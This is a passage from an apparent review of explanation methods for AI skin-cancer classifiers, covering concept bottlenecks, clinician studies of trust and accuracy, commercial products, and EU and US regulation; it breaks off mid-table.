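Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2024 by training their system on outlines as well as names. As evidence that it worked, they report that the ratio of Grad-CAM values inside the lesion to those outside was much higher than an ordinary network's. But their training penalised the system whenever its Grad-CAM maps differed from the dermatologists' outlines, which are on the lesion. A high ratio on the same kind of map shows that the training achieved its target, but it is much weaker evidence that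 the system ignores ink and rulers.

Each cell of a Grad-CAM map combines information from an area of the photograph much larger than the cell itself, so a cell in the middle of the lesion can respond to ink at the edge. Training can therefore move the bright area of the map into the lesion while the network goes on using the ink. Chanda and colleagues also scrambled the pixels that the maps marked as important and measured how far the output changed. This tests the network's actual behaviour, but only for the marked pixels, so unmarked ones could matter too. A more direct test would be to add ink and rulers to the test photographs and count how many reported signs change.

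### Tying concepts to regions

In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026) build a model that draws a separate map for each of 16 concepts. It scores each concept by averaging the highest quarter of the values on its map, then computes the diagnosis from the 16 scores. The maps are therefore part of the calculation, not pictures made afterwards. During training, a penalty discourages activity on each map outside the zone where the concept is expected. This zone is the lesion itself for shape, margin and echo pattern, and a band just below it for shadows and bright areas behind the lesion.

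| | Ordinary concept bottleneck | With zones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity inside the lesion zone | 0.149 | 0.815 |
| Strongest point inside the lesion zone | 21.1% | 91.5% |
| AUC for concepts | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| AUC for diagnosis | 0.869 | 0.892 |

The first column shows that an ordinary concept model had most of its concept activity outside the lesion. As with Grad-CAM, the gains in the first two rows are partly what the penalty trains the model to produce. Here the maps do feed into the diagnosis, so moving the activity changes the calculation, but each cell still draws on an area of the scan wider than the cell itself. The zones are also coarse, so a map for "irregular margin" satisfies the penalty even if it covers the centre of the lesion.

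The method needs an outline of each lesion for training, but no outlines of individual signs. To test how accurate the outlines had to be, Tonmoy and colleagues shrank them by increasing amounts. The AUC for diagnosis ranged from 0.853 to 0.878 with no steady trend, and was lowest with the mildest shrinkage. They suggest that outline quality matters beyond a threshold, but with only a few hundred scans, these differences could easily be due to chance.

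### Concepts that a clinician can inspect

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, make each concept visible by redrawing the lesion. An encoder converts the photograph into codes for StyleGAN, a network that generates images, and the model calculates the concept scores from those codes. To inspect "veil", the software shifts the codes in steps towards more or less veil, generates a new picture at each step, and marks the pixels that change consistently. A dermatologist can then judge whether the "more veil" picture shows a veil. If it shows more ink instead, the veil score relies on ink as a shortcut.

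This comes closer than a heatmap to testing meaning, because it shows what the model's version of the concept looks like. But a large shift can also alter features that tend to accompany the concept, which is why Fang and colleagues favour changes that appear at the smallest steps. The reconstruction the dermatologist sees may also have lost details of the real lesion.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on the 3,611 images from the 2024 melanoma dataset, whose annotators knew the diagnosis when they labelled the images. The method's average F1 score, which combines the share of reported signs that are right with the share of actual signs that the model finds, was 63%, the same as the 2024 system's. They support their claim of better localisation with example pictures but give no overlap score, even though the dataset includes dermatologists' outlines.

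### Choosing fewer, more reliable signs

ReCAP tackles wrong signs by reporting fewer of them. It consults a concept detector one sign at a time, and the detector can answer "present", "absent" or "uncertain". After a set of answers $H$, the remaining doubt about the diagnosis is

$$G(H) = 1 - \sum_y p(y \mid H)^2$$

$G$ is 0.5 when melanoma and nevus are equally likely, and 0.18 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%. ReCAP multiplies this measure of doubt by the square of the share of cases that would give the same answers, and picks the sign with the largest expected reduction in the product. It stops when $G$ is low enough, then drops any sign whose removal leaves the diagnosis unchanged and barely changes the probabilities. The diagnosis is based only on the answers, not the image, so this is a hard bottleneck with a third possible value for each sign.

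For a fixed number of questions, choosing the best next sign each time is guaranteed to achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible strategy's average reduction. The proof assumes that the detector always gives the same answer for the same image and that the probabilities are exact. If estimated gains are off by up to $\epsilon$, the bound for $k$ questions falls by $2k\epsilon$. The guarantee applies before the final pruning. On knee X-rays, where the researchers could compute the best strategy, ReCAP achieved at least 98.9% of that strategy's value.

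This guarantee concerns the choice of questions. It compares strategies that all rely on the same imperfect detector, so it doesn't promise that any reported sign is correct. The evidence for that is experimental:

| | Strongest earlier method | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with at least one wrong sign | 27.1% | 9.6% |
| Dermoscopic images (PH2) with no wrong sign | 55.8% | 80.8% |
| Average number of signs reported | 4.7 | 2.0 |
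| Diagnostic accuracy | 83.8% | 85.8% |

All rows except the second are averages over five datasets. PH2 is small, so the dermoscopy figures are rough.

ReCAP's lists are more reliable partly because they are shorter. If each sign is right 95% of the time, a list of two is fully correct in 90% of cases and a list of five in 77%. In a simulation where every sign had the same error rate, ReCAP's lists were no more reliable than other methods' lists of the same length. But on blood cell images, ReCAP's lists stayed more than 90% reliable at every length from two to ten, while other methods' lists generally became less reliable as they got longer. ReCAP can therefore also avoid signs that the detector identifies less accurately.

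Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also assume that the true signs contain everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis, which is doubtful for melanoma. In the study behind the seven-point checklist, experts who judged lesions as a whole had considerably higher specificity than the checklist, which suggests that they saw something the seven signs leave out. A dermatologist might also want to know about a sign that ReCAP dropped because it didn't affect the result.

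### Comparison

The bottlenecks in this table have no side path, and their displays include every concept and the final rule. "Post-hoc concepts" are concept vectors fitted to a finished network. The answers in that column also apply to the 2025 melanoma classifier, except that its signs describe a single lesion.

| Property | Heatmap | Post-hoc concepts | Soft bottleneck | Hard bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
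| Names a finding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describes a single lesion | Yes | Usually a whole class of images | Yes | Yes |
| Shows everything the final step used | No | No | Only if the display includes exact scores | Yes |
| Lets anyone recompute the diagnosis | No | No | Yes, from exact scores | Yes |
| Gives a correction a known effect | No | No | Yes, but it may erase leaked information | Yes |
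| Prevents leakage | Does not apply | Does not apply | No | Only if the reported signs are correct |
| Ensures that findings are correct | Does not apply | No | No | No |
| Ensures that findings come from the right part of the image | Does not apply | No | No | No |
| Corrects for labels chosen with the diagnosis known | Does not apply | No | No | No |

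## Do concept explanations help dermatologists diagnose?

A strict bottleneck guarantees that a diagnosis is based entirely on the listed signs, but patients benefit only if the list helps dermatologists make better decisions. The developers of the 2024 and 2025 melanoma classifiers tested both systems with clinicians. In the first study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence and trust, but the gain in accuracy was not significant. In the second, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. Neither study had a group that saw only heatmaps, and the few studies that compare concepts with heatmaps are small.

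### Three rounds with the same lesions

In 2022, Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose skin lesions in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. The group consisted of 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one other clinician. Each clinician received 14 lesions, seven melanomas and seven nevi, plus a repeat of one of them. The lesions were the same in every round, but nobody told the clinicians this. In the first round, they worked without AI, chose the signs behind their diagnosis from the list of signs the AI system used, and outlined them on the image. In the second round, they saw the system's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw its explanation, which named and outlined the signs and graded the evidence for them.

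| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which was not significant. With it, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 scored the same. Even with explanations, the clinicians were less accurate than the system, which had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its own.

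Half of the lesions were melanomas, so a balanced accuracy of 81% means that the system misdiagnosed about 19% of all lesions. Together with the agreement figures, this implies that clinicians' agreement with correct diagnoses rose from roughly 80% to 82%. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). This increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped clinicians reject wrong advice.

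Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used a dermatoscope had the largest drop in accuracy, although they had done best with the AI's diagnosis alone. Chanda and colleagues suggest that clinicians who already know the descriptive vocabulary benefit more. This seems plausible, because someone who can't recognise "pseudopods at the lesion margin" can't check whether the system is right about them.

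### How much did confidence and trust rise?

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's diagnoses by 18%. Both increases were statistically significant but smaller than these percentages suggest. On the study's ten-point scales, the reported averages rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust, or some 3% to 4% each.

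The figures probably differ because the larger ones average the percentage change for each image. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (down 50%), the average change is a 25% rise, even though the mean rating is still 3.

Trust depended far more on whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. Trust ratings in this study therefore seem to reflect mostly whether the clinician thought a particular answer was right, and less how reliable they considered the system in general.

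Clinicians trusted the system about as much when it was uncertain as when it was not. In 29% of the assessments, the display showed only "some evidence" for its signs. Average trust was 6.96 in these cases and 6.95 in the others. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly lower when the system was uncertain (7.69 against 7.82), so some of them may have noticed. But the warning applied to the signs, not the diagnosis, and a busy reader could easily take "some evidence of thick lines" as support for melanoma. If showing low certainty doesn't reduce trust, it can't do much to prevent automation bias.

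Chanda and colleagues also compared the signs each clinician chose in the first round with those the system later displayed. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if their signs overlapped more (a correlation of 0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation in trust). When both diagnosed a nevus, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). Many participants did not accept "melanoma simulator", the system's usual reason for diagnosing a nevus. As a check, the researchers repeated the overall comparison using trust ratings from the second round, when nobody had seen the system's signs, and found no significant correlation.

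### Can concepts feed confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias would lead clinicians to trust a system more when it gives the same reasons they do, but so would good judgement, since a sign that two readers find independently is more likely to be there. Distinguishing the two would require looking at lesions that both the clinician and the system got wrong. If shared signs raise trust as much in those cases as in the others, the explanation is reinforcing errors. The article's averages combine right and wrong diagnoses, but the published data can be sorted this way because the study recorded every clinician's unaided answer.

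A concept-based system can cause false confirmation even when every sign it lists is correct. Suppose a benign nevus has two genuine melanoma signs, and a dermatologist notices them and suspects melanoma. The two-sign rule gives the same wrong diagnosis for the same reasons, and she finds both signs when she checks the list against the lesion. The list confirms her reasons, whereas a heatmap would have left her to supply them herself. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, on tasks such as estimating age from a photograph, in which people rated machine advice as more accurate and more useful when its errors resembled human ones. A system that learns to reason like a dermatologist may well make such errors.

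Some direct evidence shows that named findings can mislead. *Proto-Caps* describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with one of three displays: a prediction of malignancy, the prediction with scores for the nodule's attributes, or the prediction with the scores and typical examples of each attribute. The explanations improved the radiologists' accuracy when the prediction was right and tended to make errors more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists still said that the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria and gave useful guidance. Six readers are too few for a reliable estimate, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger experiment with lay people who read a language model's reasons for a melanoma diagnosis.

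### The eye-tracking study

The second study by Chanda and colleagues used the 2025 classifier and had only two rounds. In the first, 76 dermatologists saw the system's diagnosis while diagnosing 16 lesions (eight melanomas and eight nevi). At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions in the same order, but saw an explanation along with the system's diagnosis. Most took part online while a webcam tracked their eyes, and 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker.

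| Balanced accuracy | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Webcam (51) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated tracker (25) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

With 16 lesions, one more correct answer adds 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was less than half a correct answer per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The group with the dedicated tracker gained 2.3 points, close to the webcam group's 3.2. Its gain was not significant, probably because the group was too small for an effect of this size to reach significance.

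Chanda and colleagues give several reasons why explanations improved accuracy this time: the dermatologists had no ratings to fill in, the classifier was more accurate, and the display showed only the sign with the highest confidence. But the gains of 0.9 points in the first study and 2.8 in the second could be two measurements of the same small effect, because the significance tests imply a margin of error of roughly two points on each.

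The second study is also weak evidence for concept bottlenecks, because the 2025 classifier computes its diagnosis separately from the signs it reports. If the explanations helped, they did so by showing the dermatologists a plausible sign, whether or not the classifier had used it.

The eye trackers counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one point. In the first round, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations on a case when they agreed with the system and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. Some of that rise must come from the extra text and outlines on the screen. Chanda and colleagues interpret the higher counts for disagreements as a sign of greater mental effort. But difficult lesions would produce both more disagreement and more fixations, so disagreement may not have caused the higher counts.

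Dermatologists looked less when they agreed with the system, which is when false confirmation is the greater risk. The explanations don't seem to have corrected for this, since Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rounds when the system was wrong. More experienced dermatologists generally made fewer fixations. Unlike in the first study, they did not benefit more from the explanations than others did. The second study measured experience in years, while the first measured it by how often clinicians said they used dermoscopy.

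### Limits of the two designs

Every participant saw the explanations last, after diagnosing the same lesions once or twice, so part of any gain in accuracy or trust may come from practice. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, citing research on radiology. That makes it less likely that participants remembered their answers, but practice can help even if they don't remember a particular image. The problem is greater in the first study, where participants had already named and outlined signs on the same lesions using the system's vocabulary. The usual remedy is to show half of the participants the explanations first.

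The share of melanomas was also far higher than in a clinic. If explanations raised sensitivity by 8.6 percentage points and lowered specificity by 3, balanced accuracy would rise by 2.8 points, as it did in the second study. But among 1,000 lesions of which 20 are melanomas, doctors would catch about two more melanomas and mistake about 29 more nevi for melanomas. Both studies also used only lesions that a doctor had considered worth a biopsy, so they didn't test how explanations affect the diagnosis of the many moles that are plainly harmless.

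For the dispute over heatmaps, the main limitation is that both studies compared a bare diagnosis only with a display that combined several things. The display named a sign and outlined its location. In the first study, it also graded the evidence, and the outlines came from Grad-CAM. An improvement could therefore come from the sign, the outline, or both, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. A study could test whether concepts are better than heatmaps by randomly assigning clinicians to a bare diagnosis, a heatmap, a list of signs, or a list with outlines, all from the same system.

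### Direct comparisons of concepts and heatmaps

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps with line drawings on skin lesions. Its system predicts four concepts that the public learns to look for (asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a large diameter) and draws strokes on the photograph where each is visible. Ten people without medical training looked at 15 to 20 lesions each and described their reasoning aloud. The participants found heatmaps less helpful than any of the drawings because the blurred edges hid the lesion's true border and size. One said that a greyed-out version of the heatmap made the colour look uneven when it wasn't. However, one participant found the strokes in the drawings slow to understand.

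The comparison was uneven because three of the four concepts concern a lesion's outline, which can be shown with a line but not with a coarse patch of colour. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure whether the participants' diagnoses were right.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians to rate textual explanations, visual explanations and combinations of the two. The physicians preferred a box around the abnormality with a written report, and rated this combination best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across all the methods, so the preferred combination may protect physicians from errors no better than the other methods.

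Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, several of which link explanations based on concepts or examples to better measured results. They found the benefit less clear for heatmaps. But the studies differ in their tasks, systems and doctors, and the reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile". On chest X-rays, the nearest thing to a controlled test is an experiment by Kayser and colleagues, in which written explanations misled doctors more than heatmaps did. Those explanations described findings in words but did not come from a concept bottleneck, so the result is only indirect evidence about lists of signs.

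### When clinicians correct the concepts

A concept bottleneck also lets the clinician correct a sign, but in earlier tests of this feature a program made the corrections and was always right. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs labelled as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis. The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and clinicians could move a slider for each concept to update the model's diagnosis. The model diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly.

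Five of the 12 clinicians never moved a slider. The other seven made 93 changes in roughly a quarter of the 120 cases, and only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. With 22 concepts, a single one may often have too little weight to change the diagnosis. About half of the changes looked like corrections, in which a clinician set a concept firmly to present or absent. The rest were smaller or repeated adjustments, which suggests the clinicians were unsure or experimenting to see how the model worked.

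Furby and colleagues also ran a larger study in which 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Of the 52 who were allowed to correct the model's reading of the cards, 23 did so. About two-thirds of their corrections were to a deliberately less accurate version of the model, which suggests that people correct a model more when it makes more mistakes.

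Across the two studies, concept explanations brought people's answers closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. The model was wrong three times in ten, so closer agreement with it is not clearly an improvement. Being able to correct the concepts, rather than only see them, made little difference to accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections often increased trust, and that this trust was sometimes misplaced.

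The dermatology participants who also had heatmaps made 11 changes, while those without heatmaps made 82. Only seven participants were active, so one or two people who made many changes could have produced this gap. The difference is therefore weak evidence that heatmaps discouraged people from questioning the concepts.

### Explanations that readers ignored

Clinicians can also ignore an explanation. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort pigmented lesions into seven diagnoses. They answered first alone, then with one of several kinds of support. Seeing a neural network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing similar images with known diagnoses did not improve accuracy, even though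 the same network selected the images.

Participants took 16.5 seconds on average to read the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds for the probabilities, and they opened fewer images as the test went on. Effort doesn't fully explain why the images didn't help, because a single probability of malignancy was quick to read and didn't help either. That probability doesn't show which of seven diseases a lesion is. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that support has to fit the task. By that standard, a list of melanoma signs suits the choice between melanoma and nevus but would be of limited use to a doctor who also has to consider five other diagnoses.

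The probabilities helped only when they were right. When the researchers altered them to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and the altered probabilities misled experts as well as beginners. Tschandl and colleagues left open whether explanations would reduce this danger. The results from the 2024 melanoma system give little reason to expect that they would, since clinicians agreed with its wrong diagnoses at least as often when they saw its explanations.

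In the same study, researchers turned a heatmap finding into a concept they could teach. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied more on the surrounding skin when it predicted actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sunlight, than when it predicted other diagnoses. The researchers reasoned that long-term sun damage is always present around these growths and that doctors miss it because they concentrate on the lesion. When they taught medical students to look for sun damage, the students' rate of correct diagnoses for pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The maps alone don't prove that the network used sun damage. The researchers had time to work out a reason and test whether it helped people, but a dermatologist seeing a patient doesn't have that time.

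### Findings written by a language model

A language model can describe findings in sentences without a fixed vocabulary or expert annotations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) tested such text on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short clinical description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now several generations old: a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

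| | Brief answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

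Only the step-by-step format was significantly better than no AI. Spitzer and colleagues think it worked because radiologists could follow the reasoning and catch mistakes. The table doesn't support this very well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer. They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong than when it was correct, which is hard to reconcile with careful checking.

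Part of the advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its steps. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but its advantage was no longer significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The harm from the list of five is clearer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who sees five named options may stop looking for a sixth.

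The result therefore doesn't show that written findings have whatever benefit a list of signs has. It also concerns a different kind of evidence. In the example Spitzer and colleagues print, the step-by-step explanation mostly restates the clinical description, whereas an explanation of a skin lesion would have to describe what the photograph shows.

Such text is usually post hoc. When a language model explains a diagnosis made by another network, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, it has no access to that network's calculations and can only suggest reasons that would fit the diagnosis. A model that explains its own diagnosis may do little better. Language models write one word at a time, and each word can depend only on what comes before it. The printed example gives the diagnosis of metastatic eye cancer first and then lists findings to support it, so the written findings can't have contributed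 to the diagnosis.

If the model wrote its findings before its diagnosis, they could influence the diagnosis, but the diagnosis wouldn't have to follow from them, because the model could still use the image directly. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations can be unfaithful. A dermatologist who read "blue-white veil" in a generated paragraph could check the lesion for a veil, but if she found none, she couldn't recompute the diagnosis without it. A developer could make that possible by having a concept bottleneck make the diagnosis and using the language model only to put the bottleneck's signs into sentences, provided that the language model added no other findings.

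## Does clinical adoption depend on explanations?

Clinics already use AI products for skin cancer that give no reasons for their results. Of four products in use in 2026, DermaSensor, Nevisense and DERM return only a score or a category, while Moleanalyzer pro offers an optional heatmap as an explanation. Clinicians say they want reasons from AI systems. But European and American law does not require a particular type of explanation, and official reviews of these products raise more doubts about accuracy, use on darker skin and who checks the result than about the lack of explanations.

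### What the products show

DermaSensor is a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. It flashes light into a lesion and measures the light that comes back. The device takes five recordings, and an algorithm compares the light at 47 wavelengths with patterns from known cancers (DermaSensor, 2026). The screen then shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further" (DermaSensor, *Device Label*). Only "Investigate Further" comes with a score, from 1 to 10, for how closely the recordings resemble those of malignant lesions. Even a score of 1 is a positive result and doesn't mean "probably harmless". The maker relates the light patterns to features such as the size of cell nuclei, but the result doesn't include these features, and a doctor couldn't check them by looking at the skin.

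Nevisense is for dermatologists who are unsure whether to biopsy a lesion. Its probe measures how strongly the lesion resists alternating currents of different frequencies. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) describes a display that shows these measurements with a score and a positive or negative result. The usual dermoscopic checklists contain no electrical signs, so the measurements don't give a dermatologist reasons she can compare with her own.

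DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, analyses photographs that staff take with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. NICE, which advises the British health service (NHS) on new treatments and devices, lists seven possible results in *The technologies*: melanoma, three other cancers or very early cancers, actinic keratosis, atypical nevus and benign. If a lesion fits more than one type, DERM reports the most serious one. Patients with a benign result leave the urgent cancer pathway, and a dermatologist reviews the photographs of those with a cancer or pre-cancer result.

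FotoFinder's Moleanalyzer pro works with dermoscopic images. Its product page, *Moleanalyzer pro*, describes an AI score and, in the online version only, an optional heatmap of the areas that contributed most to the score. FotoFinder promotes the heatmap as a way to understand the result and to see whether artefacts influenced it. Using it to check for artefacts is easier to defend, at least when the artefact is a ruler well away from the lesion.

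According to makers' and regulators' descriptions, none of the four displays identifies dermoscopic signs by name, and neither makers nor regulators mention a concept bottleneck. Some other authorised product may contain one, but makers can reach the market without it.

### What clinicians and patients ask for

Surveys suggest that clinicians want more than a score. In the chest X-ray project that Allen and colleagues review, clinicians told the developers that an AI system should support its output with probabilities and professional knowledge, and referring physicians also expected annotations on the image. The developers recommended letting users choose how many explanations to see. In a breast imaging project, clinicians reported more understanding and trust when they had heatmaps, and 85% preferred working with the AI assistant to working without it.

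There is less evidence on what dermatologists prefer. The review includes only one comparison of their preferences, a small study by Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues that covered only visual methods.

NICE's *Committee discussion* summarises interviews with 21 patients and 18 healthcare professionals who had experience of DERM and expressed different priorities. The patients were highly satisfied, especially with how quickly the service assessed them, but some accepted the AI only because a professional also reviewed the result. The professionals also found that review reassuring, but would eventually accept dropping it if the data supported this. Some professionals worried that DERM would label low-risk lesions as high risk and lead to more biopsies.

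In NICE's summary, neither group asks for the reasons behind individual results. Clinical experts and other stakeholders wanted patients to be told about waiting times and how AI performs compared with other assessments. The interviewers may not have asked about explanations, so the lack of requests for them is only weak evidence that people don't want them.

In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) similarly found that patients and clinicians generally accepted DERM as part of the diagnostic pathway. But there was substantial resistance, particularly among clinicians, to using it without any assessment by a dermatologist.

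### Stated acceptance and actual use

DERM has spread despite these reservations. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NICE has conditionally recommended DERM for NHS use for three years while researchers gather more evidence. pharmaphorum's *Skin Analytics' dermatology AI backed for NHS use* quotes a company figure of more than 165,000 patients at the time of that decision in 2025. BriefGlance's *Smartphone AI Earns Top Medical Mark to Fight Skin Cancer* (2026) put the number above 230,000. Hospitals can therefore adopt a system that returns only a category, but these figures don't show whether clinicians act on the results.

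NICE reports that in a study by Thomas and colleagues at two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharge recommendations made by the AI system DERM. Most of those patients probably didn't have cancer. DERM's sensitivity in the study was at least 96% and its specificity at least 70%. If 60 of 1,000 referred lesions were cancers, NICE's figure for urgent referrals, DERM would clear about 660 lesions, including two or three cancers. Overturning 40% of those results would send about 260 patients for further assessment and catch at most two or three cancers. The second readers may have had other reasons for overturning them, such as a noncancerous condition that needed treatment.

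A list of signs might have persuaded the readers to discharge more patients, perhaps including those in the two or three cases where DERM was wrong. Interviews can't show whether it would have, so a fair test would have to compare second readers with and without the list.

No clinician reads an explanation if the system works alone. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that DERM is authorised to make skin cancer decisions without oversight. According to BriefGlance, a newer version, DERM Zero, received European approval in June 2026 to assess skin cancer autonomously with an ordinary smartphone. Explanations could still help someone investigate a missed cancer or answer a patient's question later, but they couldn't help a doctor catch the error before the patient went home.

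### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require every algorithmic decision to be interpretable, though papers on explainable AI often claim that it does. Its Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a dermatologist considers an AI system's score and then makes her own decision about a biopsy, that decision would normally fall outside Article 22. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also concludes that the GDPR creates no universal right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision.

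Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, both about credit checks, have made the duty stricter where it applies. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Article 22 might therefore still apply to a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow the AI, even if a doctor signs the form. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

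A strict concept bottleneck could easily provide that kind of answer, for example that the result would have been "nevus" without the atypical network. Other methods could too, for example by altering the photograph and running the system again. But this right belongs to the patient and doesn't oblige a maker to put an explanation on the dermatologist's screen.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that hospitals and other users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover performance, limitations and human oversight. Under the Act's article on oversight, the people overseeing a system should be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output.

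These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. For standalone high-risk systems, they apply from 2 December 2027. The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but this right doesn't cover medical devices.

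The requirement to "interpret the output" does not necessarily require knowing how the device produced it. A doctor can interpret "Investigate Further, 3" correctly without knowing which wavelengths produced the 3, if the instructions tell her how often lesions with that score turn out to be malignant. A maker might choose a heatmap or a list of signs to help meet the Act's requirements, but the Act does not name either as the required method.

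### FDA requirements

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. This gives the makers of such software a reason to explain its output. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding explanations can't exempt a skin imaging system from FDA regulation.

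In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, makers should communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and, where appropriate, information about the model.

The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) sets binding requirements for skin cancer devices such as Nevisense, which advise doctors trained in diagnosing the disease. The order took effect in April 2026. The maker must show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it. The device alone must detect at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. Tests must include patients of different ages and skin types, with lesions on different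 parts of the body. The label must describe the people whose data trained the algorithm, name the groups for whom it may perform poorly, and help doctors interpret every output.

The order does not require a heatmap, a list of signs or any other explanation of an individual result. Explanations could help a manufacturer pass the accuracy test if they made dermatologists more accurate, but a diagnosis without an explanation can also do this. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, the diagnosis alone produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy.

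Most members of the FDA's outside advisory panel wanted more evidence about these devices' performance, benefits and risks in real use before the agency relaxed its rules. The FDA disagreed, but it added a requirement to monitor devices after they go on sale, which it can waive if the earlier data are good enough. Panel members also asked for transparency about how companies develop their algorithms, which is different from explaining a result to the doctor who receives it.

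### Prospective evidence without explanations

In a prospective study, researchers decide how to test a system before they recruit new patients, which makes it harder to choose favourable cases. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested an open-source algorithm this way at eight German university hospitals. Between 2021 and 2023, doctors took six photographs of each of 1,910 suspected melanomas, then removed the lesions for examination under a microscope. The algorithm averaged its predictions over the six photographs and gave no explanation.

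The researchers used one hospital's lesions to set the algorithm's threshold and tested it on the 1,571 lesions from the other seven. They compared it with the diagnoses that doctors in the dermatology departments had made while examining the patients. The last two rows of the table follow from the published counts and show what would happen under two simple ways of combining the answers:

| Who calls the lesion melanoma | Melanomas detected (of 653) | Other lesions cleared (of 918) |
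|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 479 (73%) | 760 (83%) |
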